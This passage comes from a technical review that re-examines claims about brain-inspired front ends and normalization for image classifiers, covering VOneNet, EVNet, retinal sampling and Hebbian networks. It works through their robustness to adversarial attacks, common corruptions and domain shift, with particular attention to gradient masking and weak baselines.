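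Su and Kempe also conclude that the V1 front end needs its neuronal noise in particular, since accuracy under PGD fell to zero with plain noise. On ImageNet, Dapello and colleagues had found that plain noise worked about as well. The results may disagree only because Su and Kempe's plain noise was too weak. The strongest they tried on the V1 front end was 0.35. With their settings ($a=0.35$, $b=0.07$), the neuronal noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.07}/0.35=0.76$ for a silent unit and $\sqrt{0.324}/0.35=1.63$ for a unit with an average response.

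The comparison with random filters is more informative. With neuronal noise after fixed random filters, accuracy under PGD was 0.1%, so noise alone isn't enough at this budget. The V1 filters alone weren't enough either. This agrees with the ImageNet finding that filters and noise work better together. However, random filters may produce responses of a different size, which would change the relative strength of the noise.

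### EVNet and the larger budgets on ImageNet

Su and Kempe's networks were very small, and the V1 filters were designed for larger images than CIFAR-10's. Piper and colleagues ran the missing test on ImageNet. Their network, EVNet, puts a model of the retina and thalamus that includes divisive normalization in front of a slightly modified VOneNet front end. They attacked it with 64 steps of PGD on 5,000 images, using four budgets for each norm. The two smallest budgets for each norm come from the original VOneNet paper.

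| Norm | Budget | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0 | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| L-infinity | 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| L-infinity | 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| L-infinity | 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.15 | 37.2% | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| L2 | 0.6 | 1.8% | 42.3% | 48.0% |
| L2 | 2.4 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
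| L2 | 9.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L1 | 40 | 33.6% | 64.5% | 64.0% |
| L1 | 160 | 1.7% | 37.3% | 44.5% |
| L1 | 640 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| L1 | 2560 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The L2 budgets here come from the paper's results table. The methods section gives the two largest as 1.2 and 2.4, but the budgets for the other norms increase fourfold at each step, which suggests the table is right.

The original VOneNet result reproduced well. Averaged over the six smaller attacks, VOneResNet50 scored 50.5%, compared with 51.1% in 2020. The replication isn't fully independent, because Marques worked on both papers, but it used new training runs with three random seeds. In the same table, the gain disappears quickly as the perturbations grow, and at 4/255 VOneResNet50 classified about one image in 80 correctly.

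EVNet's advantage over VOneNet is clearest at the second budget for each norm, where it is between 5.7 and 8.4 points. At the smallest budgets, the two networks are about equal. At 4/255, EVNet's accuracy is two and a half times VOneNet's, but the difference is only 1.8 points, and EVNet still misclassifies 97 of every 100 images.

Averages hide this. Piper and colleagues report a mean over all twelve attacks of 28.3% for EVNet and 31.3% for a ResNet50 adversarially trained at 4/255, which makes the two look similar. This seems to be the adversarially trained network from the VOneNet paper, since its clean accuracy is also 62.4%. It averaged 52.3% there on the six smaller attacks. If it did equally well this time, its average on the six larger attacks must have been about 10%:

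$$\frac{12\times31.3-6\times52.3}{6}\approx10.3$$

EVNet's average on those six was 2.7%, and VOneNet's was 1.6%. Almost all of EVNet's mean score therefore comes from very small perturbations.

Adding PRIME, a stronger data augmentation method that trains on randomly altered images, raised EVNet's mean accuracy under attack only from 28.3% to 30.7%, still slightly below the adversarially trained network. Piper and colleagues' claim that EVNet with PRIME surpasses adversarial training refers to a score that gives equal weight to attacks, common corruptions and domain shifts.

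The gap is wider against the newer adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues list. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the ResNet-101 kept 42.2% and Swin-L kept 62.3%. AutoAttack works properly on networks without noise and is usually stronger than PGD. Both networks are larger than a ResNet50, but size is unlikely to explain the difference between 3.0% and 42.2%.

### What EVNet's normalization contributes

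EVNet allows a more direct test of normalization than VOneNet, because VOneNet's front end has no normalization to remove. Piper and colleagues removed one part of EVNet at a time, retrained the network, and ran the six smaller attacks.

| Change to EVNet | Mean under attack | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 70.5% |
| No divisive normalization of contrast | 53.5% | 70.7% |
| No adjustment for overall brightness | 55.1% | 69.8% |
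| No P-cell pathway (colour) | 46.7% | 60.7% |
| No noise in the retina and thalamus stage | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| No V1 stage | 51.8% | 71.6% |

Removing divisive normalization lowered accuracy under attack by 0.3 points, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. Removing the adjustment for brightness, another kind of gain control, raised accuracy under attack by 1.3 points. Piper and colleagues suggest that the normalization stages reduce sensitivity to perturbations, but their own results under attack don't support this. Removing the P-cell pathway, which carries all of the model's colour information, caused the largest drop in accuracy under attack, 7.1 points. Clean accuracy fell by 9.8 points, however, so much of that drop probably reflects weaker recognition in general. Removing the earlier noise source lowered accuracy under attack by 5.3 points while clean accuracy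 rose, even though the researchers increased the noise in the V1 stage to compensate.

This is the cleanest evidence so far on normalization, and it is negative. It applies to one normalization stage with fixed weights near the start of the network, at attack budgets no larger than 1/255 in L-infinity. The back end kept batch normalization throughout, and normalization in later layers could behave differently.

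The front end as a whole also helps networks other than ResNet50. At 1/255, it raised accuracy from 2.0% to 31.1% in EfficientNet-B0 and from 0.7% to 19.0% in CORnet-Z. However, clean accuracy fell more than it did in ResNet50, by 6.7 and 8.5 points respectively.

The checks for gradient masking were reasonable but narrow, because they all used PGD. PGD can follow a gradient through EVNet's noise because each noisy response equals a smooth function of the input plus a random draw that the attack can hold fixed. Accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, and extra steps and extra gradients made little difference. A transfer attack from a copy of EVNet with less noise would test for masking in a different way, and the copy would be easy to make.

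### Divisive normalization with Hebbian training

Normalization did seem to help in a network that uses it in many layers. In *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022) changed the first six blocks of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. They wanted each layer to have a few strong activations instead of many weak ones, because they expected strong activations to be harder to corrupt.

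Each of the six blocks has three unusual features. During training, an extra Hebbian term in the loss strengthens the most active tenth of the units at each position and weakens the rest. Divisive normalization then makes the units at each position compete, and a threshold sets all but the strongest 20% of activations to zero.

The normalization divides each activation $y_k$ by a mixture of two averages:

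$$z_k=\frac{y_k}{s\,M_{\max}+(1-s)\,M}$$

Here $M$ is the mean activation at that position in the image, $M_{\max}$ is the highest such mean at any position, and $s$ is 0.1. The first term serves the same purpose as the constant in the cortical formula. Suppose a patch of sky has a mean activation that is 1% of $M_{\max}$. Dividing by $M$ alone would scale it up to the same level as everything else. With the first term included, the divisor is $0.1+0.9\times0.01=0.109$ times $M_{\max}$, so the patch ends up at about 9% of that level. Because the first term scales with the image, changing the overall contrast still doesn't affect the output.

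Cekic and colleagues tested the network with AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, then removed each feature in turn:

| Network | Clean | Under attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| All three features | 87.3% | 21.5% |
| Batch normalization in place of divisive | 90.4% | 12.3% |
| No Hebbian term | 89.7% | 8.8% |
| No threshold | 89.9% | 3.7% |

The network lost 9.2 points when batch normalization replaced divisive normalization, so normalization seems to matter here. But divisive normalization only helped when the other two features were present. With it and just one of them, the network did worse under attack than an ordinary VGG-16. In a workshop paper on the same design, *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks*, Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022) report that each extra block of this kind increased robustness and slightly lowered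 clean accuracy. They could not train a network with more than six such blocks.

The attack passed through every stage, but the threshold is a reason to doubt the result. The threshold closely resembles the winner-take-all function that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and it can cause the same sudden jumps. It also accounts for more of the measured robustness than either of the other two features, as we would expect if it were masking the gradient.

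Cekic and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain their model's robustness because gradient-free attacks did no better than gradient attacks, but this is weak evidence. The slope-averaging attack that broke winner-take-all and BPDA with a smooth approximation of the threshold would be better tests.

Even if accuracy stays at 21.5% under such an attack, that is low. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy on the same images under 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget four times as large.

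### Uneven sampling in the retina

The most thorough checks come from a study of a different feature of vision. The retina samples an image densely where the eye is looking and more sparsely with distance from that point. Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, resampled images this way around five fixed points and averaged the network's scores. In a second design, they cropped the image at several sizes around each point, shrank the crops to the same size and gave each its own branch of the network, to imitate the range of scales in V1.

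Both designs improved accuracy under attack by up to about 30 percentage points at perturbation budgets up to 0.02, or about 5/255, but made little difference at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was close to zero at 0.05, and both designs did worse than an adversarially trained network. Retinal sampling barely reduced accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet it scored 62.9%, compared with 61.3% for an ordinary network that also averaged over several views of each image and 56.3% for the second design.

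The gradient always passed through the resampling or cropping. The five points were the same every time, so there was no noise to average over. Vuyyuru and colleagues confirmed that accuracy reached zero at a large budget, that PGD was at least as strong as FGSM, and that transfer attacks and a gradient-free attack were weaker than PGD. Most of their tests used only 5 or 20 steps, but running PGD for up to 1,000 steps hardly lowered accuracy further.

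Vuyyuru and colleagues also tested a version that resampled the image evenly. It was less robust than the ordinary network, so the benefit of retinal sampling comes from its unevenness and not from losing detail in general. They suspect that uneven sampling makes the network rely on larger features. Retinal sampling doesn't involve normalization, but it gives a designer another option at small budgets, with better evidence against masking than VOneNet has.

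### Attacks that went around the brain-like part

A defence can look very strong if the attack doesn't account for it. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a model of the retina's photoreceptors in front of three standard networks. Gap junctions are direct electrical links between neighbouring cells. In this model, they let current spread from each cell to its neighbours, which smooths the image. Yue and colleagues simulated the cells for 300 milliseconds per image and passed the peak voltages to the networks.

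Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, the networks' accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10 images was 47.5% with ResNet50, 68.4% with VGG19 and 43.6% with Inception-V3. With random black and white pixels added to the training images, the ResNet50 version reached 83.1%, close to its accuracy on clean images. That would be extraordinary for a network without adversarial training.

But they had computed the attack on the classifier without the retina model, then passed the finished adversarial images through the retina model before classifying them, so the attack could not take the smoothing into account. Another warning sign is that a single step of FGSM did more damage to the ResNet50 version trained with random pixels than 30 steps of PGD with twice the budget. That version kept 75.7% under FGSM with a step of 0.015.

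Yue and colleagues then rewrote the retina model as an equivalent 600-layer recurrent network that passes gradients, and attacked it again with FGSM and PGD. This time the attacks succeeded and the gain in robustness disappeared. They conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the gradient. They still see the mechanism as useful to an animal, because the cortex sends no error signals back to the retina. That may be relevant to biology, but it doesn't help an engineer, because an attacker with a copy of the model can compute its gradient.

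*A GPU-based computational framework that bridges neuron simulation and artificial intelligence* has the same gap, but no follow-up. It describes a network of biologically detailed simulated neurons. Under attack, the network's accuracy was about 19% higher than an ordinary network's on handwritten digits and 17% higher on pictures of clothing. The adversarial images came from running FGSM on a separate 20-layer ResNet. This treats both networks equally, but it measures only how well they resist adversarial examples made for another network. It doesn't test the detailed network against attacks designed to exploit its own weaknesses.

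*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied a network of 45,669 simulated neurons whose connections follow the fly's actual wiring. A small decoder used the network's activity to judge whether an approaching object would hit the observer. The attacker could change the pattern on the object's surface, and the gradient ran all the way back through the decoder, the fly model and the 3D graphics that drew the scene.

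The model handled flicker and noise well, but its accuracy collapsed under attack. Similar networks without the fly's detailed wiring, including one with the same number of connections, were more robust to almost every kind of perturbation. The attack worked by reversing a simple signal of motion, the delayed correlation between neighbouring points. Patterns designed only to reverse that signal, without access to the network, also made the model fail. A well-known illusion that makes real flies see motion backwards reverses the same signal. Copying a biological circuit can therefore copy its weaknesses, which an attacker may be able to find in the neuroscience literature.

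### Networks that resist one step and not many

*Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) compared three ways of training networks whose connections could not be negative: standard backpropagation, an earlier Hebbian method by Krotov and Hopfield, and the paper's own Hebbian rule, which leaves about 90% of connections at zero.

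Under FGSM, both Hebbian networks lost accuracy more gradually than the standard one. Under 40-step PGD, the Krotov–Hopfield network's accuracy dropped sharply, so its apparent robustness depended on the attack being weak. Inoue and colleagues report that their own network was stable under PGD up to a budget of 0.1 and then lost accuracy steadily.

The attacks used the complete networks, but Inoue and colleagues don't describe any checks for gradient masking. Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks were also very stable under attack, so a tester should first count the exact zeros in the gradient, which would take minutes. Inoue and colleagues' networks are also weak classifiers. With non-negative connections, the new rule reached 90.8% on MNIST and 34.0% on CIFAR-10, so even a confirmed gain might not carry over to a practical network.

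### Verdicts

The table sorts the claims by outcome and includes three defences that other researchers re-tested, as described in the previous section. "Survived" means the claim held against the attacks tried so far, at the stated budget.

| Verdict | Claim | Did the gradient pass through the brain-like part? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived | VOneNet beats an ordinary network at 1/255 | Yes | 30.4% against 0.4% on ImageNet |
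| Survived | EVNet beats VOneNet at 1/255 | Yes | 38.8% against 30.4%, PGD only |
| Survived | Uneven retinal sampling helps up to about 5/255 | Yes | Gains of up to 30 points, with a wide range of checks |
| Survived | Wavelets with noise beat the V1 front end at 8/255 | Yes | 24.8% against 9.5% on CIFAR-10 |
| Shrank | VOneNet is nearly as robust as adversarial training | Yes | 9.5% against 26.2% at 8/255 |
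| Shrank | *Ensemble everything everywhere* is robust at 8/255 | Yes | From 61.8% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 |
| Failed | Divisive normalization makes EVNet harder to attack | Yes | 53.8% with it, 53.5% without |
| Failed | A gap-junction filter protects a network | Only in the second test | The gain disappeared in that test |
| Failed | The fly's wiring makes a network harder to attack | Yes | Networks without it were more robust |
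| Failed | Krotov–Hopfield networks resist attack | Yes | Held under FGSM, dropped sharply under PGD |
| Failed | Saturated units resist attack | Yes, after rescaling | From 96.6% to 1.7% in a replication |
| Failed | Winner-take-all adds to adversarial training | Yes, using estimated slopes | From 50.0% to 0.16% |
| Untested | Divisive normalization helps alongside Hebbian training and a threshold | Yes, but the threshold may mask it | 21.5% at 2/255, no adaptive attack |
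| Untested | Inoue and colleagues' sparse networks resist PGD | Yes | No checks for masking |
| Untested | Biologically detailed neurons resist attack | No | Transferred FGSM images only |

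## Measure the gains under corruption and domain shift

Gradient masking can't produce a gain under corruption or domain shift, because these tests don't involve a search for inputs that fool the model. Researchers blur images or collect sketches without looking at the model. A gain can still be misleading, because the network may have improved for a reason unrelated to normalization, or the comparison may be biased in its favor.

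### Other explanations for a gain

A network can easily score better on ImageNet-C by ignoring fine detail. In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) trained eight versions of the VOneNet front end, each followed by a ResNet18, on Tiny ImageNet. One version kept only the Gabor filters that respond to coarse stripes, and another kept only those that respond to stripes of medium width. The last column gives the mean over all 15 corruptions.

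| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Low contrast | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 58.9% | 19.8% | 14.5% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 23.2% |
| Complete V1 front end | 52.3% | 28.7% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 6.2% | 24.5% |
| No neuronal noise | 56.0% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Coarse filters only | 39.0% | 31.2% | 33.4% | 13.9% | 4.7% | 27.3% |
| Middle filters only | 49.3% | 31.1% | 29.2% | 19.5% | 7.1% | 30.0% |

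With coarse filters only, the network lost a third of its clean accuracy, yet its mean accuracy under corruption was 18% higher, in relative terms, than ResNet18's. It gained under noise and blur, which mostly damage fine detail that it doesn't use. It did much worse in fog and at low contrast, which disturb coarse structure. This pattern, together with the loss on clean images, is characteristic of a network that uses only coarse filters. Seven of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise or blur, so the mean favours such a network.

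Neuronal noise also seems to reduce accuracy in fog. The complete front end scored 17.7%, while the version without noise scored 22.4%, about the same as ResNet18. This is probably because fog weakens the front end's responses, which makes the noise larger relative to them.

A weak baseline can make a method appear to improve accuracy when it doesn't. The first block of a standard ResNet18 shrinks the image fourfold in each direction, which is too much for an image 64 pixels wide. Baidya and colleagues reduced this to twofold to match their front end, and the baseline's clean accuracy rose from 50.5% to 58.9%. The noise-free front end lowers clean accuracy by 3 points relative to this better baseline, but it would have seemed to raise it by more than 5 points relative to the original ResNet18.

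Each version of the front end did badly on different corruptions, so Baidya and colleagues averaged the outputs of all eight. The ensemble scored 31.0% on corrupted images and 59.3% on clean ones. Some of the improvement under corruption comes from using eight networks, since eight ordinary ResNet18s reached 25.3% on corrupted images and eight copies of the complete front end reached 27.9%. The rest seems to come from the variety of front ends. Baidya and colleagues report a 38% gain for the ensemble, the mean of the relative gains in four categories of corruption. The relative gain in mean accuracy is 34%.

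An ensemble of eight networks takes about eight times the computation, so they also trained single networks to imitate it. A network with a noise-free front end trained this way gained 13% under corruption and kept 98% of ResNet18's clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet18 trained the same way hardly improved, which suggests the front end matters for this method.

### What normalization adds to a V1 front end

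Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, tested divisive normalization more directly by adding a layer of it to the V1 stage of a VOneNet to make VOneNetDN. Its accuracy on common corruptions was 18% higher than the ordinary network's, in relative terms, and its clean accuracy was 99% of the ordinary network's. VOneNetDN lost so little clean accuracy that discarding fine detail is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

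However, the ordinary network lacks both the Gabor filters and the normalization, so the 18% is their combined effect. Three related studies each compared a V1 front end without divisive normalization or neuronal noise against a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. They are Baidya and colleagues' study, Barbulescu and colleagues' study, and the first EVNet paper, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024).

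| Study | ResNet18, mean under corruption | With V1 front end | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidya and colleagues | 23.2% | 24.1% | 4% |
| Barbulescu and colleagues | 22.1% | 23.9% | 8% |
| First EVNet paper | 22.0% | 24.3% | 10% |

If the filters contributed a similar amount to VOneNetDN, its normalization added a relative gain of roughly 7% to 13%. With a baseline of 22% or 23%, that would be about 2 to 3 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it combines networks from different studies, in which the filters' own contribution varied from 4% to 10%. A fair test would be to train VOneNetDN with and without the normalization layer, using several random seeds, and report both accuracies in percentage points.

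### How much the choice of filters matters

The filters' contribution also depends on how the designer chooses their settings. Two studies seem to disagree about how much accuracy under corruption drops when the settings are drawn uniformly instead of from primate data. Barbulescu and colleagues found that networks lost 8.7% of their accuracy, while Dapello and colleagues found a drop of only 1.1 points.

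Most of this disagreement comes from the units. The 8.7% loss is relative, as the mean fell from 23.9% to 21.8%, or 2.1 points. The 1.1-point loss on ImageNet was from 40.0%, which is a relative loss of 2.8%. Measured in points, the first loss is about twice the second, not eight times as large.

Other differences between the experiments could explain the remaining gap. Barbulescu and colleagues used smaller images and no neuronal noise, and they allowed filters with stripes about twice as fine as in the ImageNet study. With uniform sampling, this produced many filters with very fine stripes and very small receptive fields (the patch of the image that a filter covers). These filters, which are almost absent from primate V1, responded more strongly than the others.

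Barbulescu and colleagues estimated each filter group's influence on the rest of the network by multiplying the number of filters in the group by their average response and by the average size of the next layer's weights on them. The weights on similar filters were similar across the two networks (correlation 0.75), but each group's overall influence was barely correlated between them (0.18) because the networks contained different numbers of each type of filter.

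They argue that the primate settings don't simply filter out fine detail. Both networks had similar numbers of fine filters, and the one with primate settings did slightly better on clean images, at 56.6% against 55.7%. This rules out a crude filter like the coarse-only network above, but not a milder one, because they also found that the primate settings shifted influence towards somewhat coarser filters.

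### EVNet's two normalization stages

EVNet, the network that puts a model of the retina and thalamus before the V1 stage, normalizes twice. Piper and colleagues first apply light adaptation, which adjusts for overall brightness:

$$x_{\text{LA}}=\frac{x-\bar x}{\bar x}$$

Here $x$ is a pixel value and $\bar x$ is the mean over the whole image and all three colour channels. Light adaptation cancels a change in the strength of the light. For example, pixel values of (0.1, 0.3) have a mean of 0.2 and become (−0.5, 0.5), and doubling the brightness to (0.2, 0.6) gives the same output. Haze is harder to remove because it adds light everywhere. If it adds 0.4 to both original pixels, they become (0.5, 0.7), with a mean of 0.6, and the output shrinks to (−0.17, 0.17), losing two thirds of the contrast.

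The next step is a set of centre-surround filters, which subtract a broad local average from a narrow one:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\right)-\frac{k_s}{k_c}\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\right)$$

In this formula $x$ and $y$ are distances from the filter's centre, $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and surround, and $k_s/k_c$ is the surround's relative strength. Contrast normalization then divides each filter's output $u$ by the local contrast:

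$$u_{\text{CN}}=\frac{u}{\left(c_{50}+\sqrt{u^2 * w_{\text{CN}}}\right)^n}$$

The term $u^2 * w_{\text{CN}}$ is a weighted average of nearby squared outputs, with weights that decrease smoothly with distance. This is divisive normalization with a local pool, and $c_{50}$ is the constant in the divisor. The first EVNet used $c_{50}=0.3$ and $n=1$. With those values, an output of 0.5 among equally strong neighbours becomes 0.5/0.8 = 0.63. If haze reduces all the outputs to 0.17, the same output becomes 0.17/0.47 = 0.36. Normalization therefore reduces a threefold loss of contrast to about 1.75-fold, so in theory EVNet should do well in fog.

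The first EVNet used a local mean for light adaptation and applied contrast normalization to only one of its four channels, the one without colour. Piper and colleagues applied it to all four. They also started with a local mean, but when they fitted the model to recordings from the thalamus, the local region kept growing until it covered nearly the whole image. They switched to a global mean, which can't remove a shadow that falls across half the image.

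### From small images to ImageNet

The first EVNet paper tested each stage on Tiny ImageNet without neuronal noise. The accuracies below are means over the 15 corruptions, and the relative gains are the ones the paper reports.

| Front end | ResNet18 | Relative gain | VGG16 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | | 16.8% | |
| V1 stage | 24.3% | 10.3% | 17.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina stage | 24.7% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 13.7% |
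| Both (EVNet) | 26.0% | 18.1% | 20.4% | 20.7% |

The larger relative gain, 20.7%, amounts to 3.6 points, less than the 3.9 points of the other gain. The V1 stage alone helped much less with VGG16 than with ResNet18, so its benefit depends on the network that follows it. Using both stages lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points with ResNet18 and 1.5 with VGG16. The paper didn't remove the normalization from the retina stage, so these gains could come from that stage's filters.

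The paper's scores for individual corruptions are less reliable than the means. It reports 9.3% for ResNet18 under brightness changes and 24.1% under contrast changes, but Baidya and colleagues measured 28.6% and 10.5% for the same kind of network. Some columns are probably mislabelled, which wouldn't affect the means.

On full-size ImageNet, EVNet gained 3.1 points, a relative gain of 8%. The gain in points was close to that on Tiny ImageNet, but the relative gain was less than half as large. The gain also varied a lot between kinds of corruption.

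| Corruption | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 38.8% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Snow, frost and fog | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Digital and brightness | 49.5% | 52.2% | 53.5% |

Piper and colleagues call the fourth row "weather", a category that normally includes brightness. Their overall means match the category figures only if brightness is counted in the digital group instead.

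The noise corruptions account for about two thirds of EVNet's overall gain. On the other 12 corruptions, its mean accuracy is only 1.3 points above ResNet50's, and VOneNet's is 0.3 points above. On snow, frost and fog, EVNet is 5.5 points worse than ResNet50, which is the opposite of what the haze calculation suggests. Neuronal noise may be the reason, since the first EVNet had none and its paper reports gains in every category, including weather. But the two versions of EVNet also differ in image size and in the design of their retina stages, so neuronal noise isn't a complete explanation.

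Two other networks showed the same pattern. With EVNet's front end, mean accuracy under corruption rose from 30.3% to 34.1% in EfficientNet-B0 and from 18.0% to 21.3% in CORnet-Z. Both gained at least 12 points under noise but lost accuracy under snow, frost and fog.

### Removing EVNet's normalization

Piper and colleagues also tested the versions of EVNet with one part removed under corruption and domain shift, using two training runs of each.

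| Change to EVNet | All corruptions | Noise | Snow, frost and fog | Domain shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 39.6% | 30.6% | 38.1% |
| No contrast normalization | 41.7% | 39.2% | 30.4% | 38.0% |
| No light adaptation | 40.4% | 35.2% | 29.2% | 37.4% |
| No P-cell pathway (colour) | 34.9% | 42.7% | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| No noise in the retina stage | 41.9% | 39.9% | 32.2% | 37.4% |
| No V1 stage | 42.7% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 38.2% |

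Removing contrast normalization changed EVNet's accuracy by 0.2 points under corruption and 0.1 under domain shift, no more than the variation between training runs. It also made no real difference under attack. But it made EVNet less like V1, lowering its score from 0.61 to 0.37 on a test of surround suppression, the weakening of a neuron's response when a pattern extends beyond its receptive field. This is a reason to keep contrast normalization in a realistic model of V1, but not in a model meant only to be robust.

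Light adaptation was more useful. Removing it lowered the score by 1.5 points under corruption and 0.7 under domain shift, with the largest drop under noise. This is the best evidence from EVNet that gain control helps with corruption, but the stage both subtracts the mean and divides by it, and removing the two operations together can't show which of them helped.

On full-size images, EVNet did slightly better under corruption without its V1 stage, although adding that stage to the retina stage had helped on Tiny ImageNet. A designer who cares only about corruption could therefore leave out the V1 stage for full-size images.

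These results don't directly contradict VOneNetDN, because EVNet normalizes before the V1 filters and VOneNetDN normalizes at the V1 stage, and the position could matter. But of the published results described here for the two models, only EVNet's compare absolute accuracy with and without normalization, and they show almost no effect.

### Cartoons, drawings and sketches

EVNet's gain under domain shift was larger than its gain under corruption, at 4.7 points on average over five test sets.

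| Test set | Source of the images | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Cartoon | photographs altered by software | 51.2% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| ImageNet-Drawing | photographs altered by software | 20.9% | 30.5% | 33.9% |
| Stylized ImageNet, 16 categories | photographs with the textures of paintings | 36.3% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| ImageNet-R | collected art, toys and other renditions | 35.4% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
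| ImageNet-Sketch | collected sketches | 23.3% | 23.1% | 22.7% |

More than half of the average gain comes from ImageNet-Drawing, where software turns ImageNet photographs into coloured-pencil drawings. This change is closer to a corruption than to a new kind of picture, because the objects and their poses stay the same. On the two collected sets, EVNet gained 2.7 points on one and lost 0.6 on the other. Piper and colleagues chose the five sets partly because early vision might help with them, so the average may overstate the benefit on other kinds of domain shift.

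The researchers also measured shape bias, how often a network classifies an image by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly rely on shape. EVNet's shape bias was 48.9%, compared with 18.8% for ResNet50. When the researchers removed EVNet's colour pathway, its shape bias rose to 77.8%, but its accuracy under domain shift fell to 33.6%, about the same as ResNet50's. A higher shape bias is therefore poor evidence that a network will handle new kinds of pictures.

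### Comparison with data augmentation

A designer can also train the network on altered images, which is simpler than building a front end. Piper and colleagues tested one such method, PRIME, with and without a brain-like front end.

| Network | Corruption | Domain shift | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 39.1% | 33.3% | 75.4% |
| EVResNet50 | 41.9% | 38.1% | 70.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 32.5% | 39.5% | 62.4% |
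| ResNet50 with PRIME | 52.6% | 42.8% | 76.0% |
| VOneResNet50 with PRIME | 53.4% | 44.3% | 74.0% |
| EVResNet50 with PRIME | 53.2% | 44.2% | 72.0% |

PRIME alone raised ResNet50's accuracy under corruption by 13.5 points and slightly improved its clean accuracy. EVNet's front end alone raised accuracy under corruption by 2.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5 points.

Piper and colleagues report that adding EVNet to PRIME improved robustness by a further 6.2%, meaning 6.2 points on their combined score. Accuracy rose by 16.4 points under attack, mostly at very small perturbation budgets, but by only 0.6 under corruption and 1.4 under domain shift. Clean accuracy fell by 4 points. For someone who doesn't expect adversarial attacks, the gains under corruption and domain shift are too small to justify that loss. VOneNet with PRIME did about as well on both and lost only 2 points on clean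 images.

On Tiny ImageNet, the V1 front end also did no better than adding Gaussian noise to training images, a much simpler method. Baidya and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with noise on half of its images, which gave a relative gain of 11% under corruption and a relative loss of 6% on clean images. The complete V1 front end gave a relative gain of about 9% and a relative loss of 11%.

### Haze, darkness and street scenes

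The corruptions in ImageNet-C mostly do more than change brightness or contrast. Tests that change only these should suit normalization better. Perez and Yu, in *Normalize Filters! Classical Wisdom for Deep Vision* (2025), designed such tests for a related method that normalizes a filter's weights instead of its activity. They split each filter into its positive weights $w^+$ and the sizes of its negative weights $w^-$, then divide each part by its own sum:

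$$w_i\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{w_i^+}{\sum_k w_k^+}-\frac{w_i^-}{\sum_k w_k^-}$$

A filter with weights (2, −1) responds to a uniform grey patch, and haze changes that response. Normalization changes the weights to (1, −1), so the filter gives zero for any uniform patch, and adding the same amount of light to every pixel no longer changes its response. EVNet's light adaptation only partly corrects for this added light. The normalization isn't gain control, because multiplying the contrast still multiplies the response.

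Perez and Yu trained a ResNet34 with normalized filters on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it on images with altered brightness and contrast. They compared it with CLIP, a much larger model trained on images and captions from the web.

| Test images | ResNet34 | With normalized filters | CLIP, large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.3% | 73.2% | 68.1% |
| Random change to the whole image | 68.6% | 72.8% | 67.4% |
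| Change that varies across the image | 64.5% | 71.7% | 66.7% |
| Change centred on one spot | 36.8% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
| Whole image, with a large fixed shift | 2.1% | 67.0% | 49.1% |

The gains over ResNet34 are large, but the comparison with CLIP is harder to interpret. CLIP starts 5 points lower because it wasn't trained specifically on ImageNet's categories. In the first three tests it loses at most 2.5 points, while the network with normalized filters loses up to 5.1. CLIP does clearly worse only after the large fixed shift, which adds the same amount to every pixel. Subtracting each image's mean would undo that shift without changing the filters.

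The gains were smaller outside these tests. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 34.2% on real low-light photographs. It rose from 63.3% to 71.4% on the ImageNet photographs with the highest natural contrast, and from 65.4% to 69.2% on those with the lowest. Accuracy changed very little on ImageNet-C itself, improving under brightness changes and falling under snow. Perez and Yu give no error bars, so the smaller differences could be chance.

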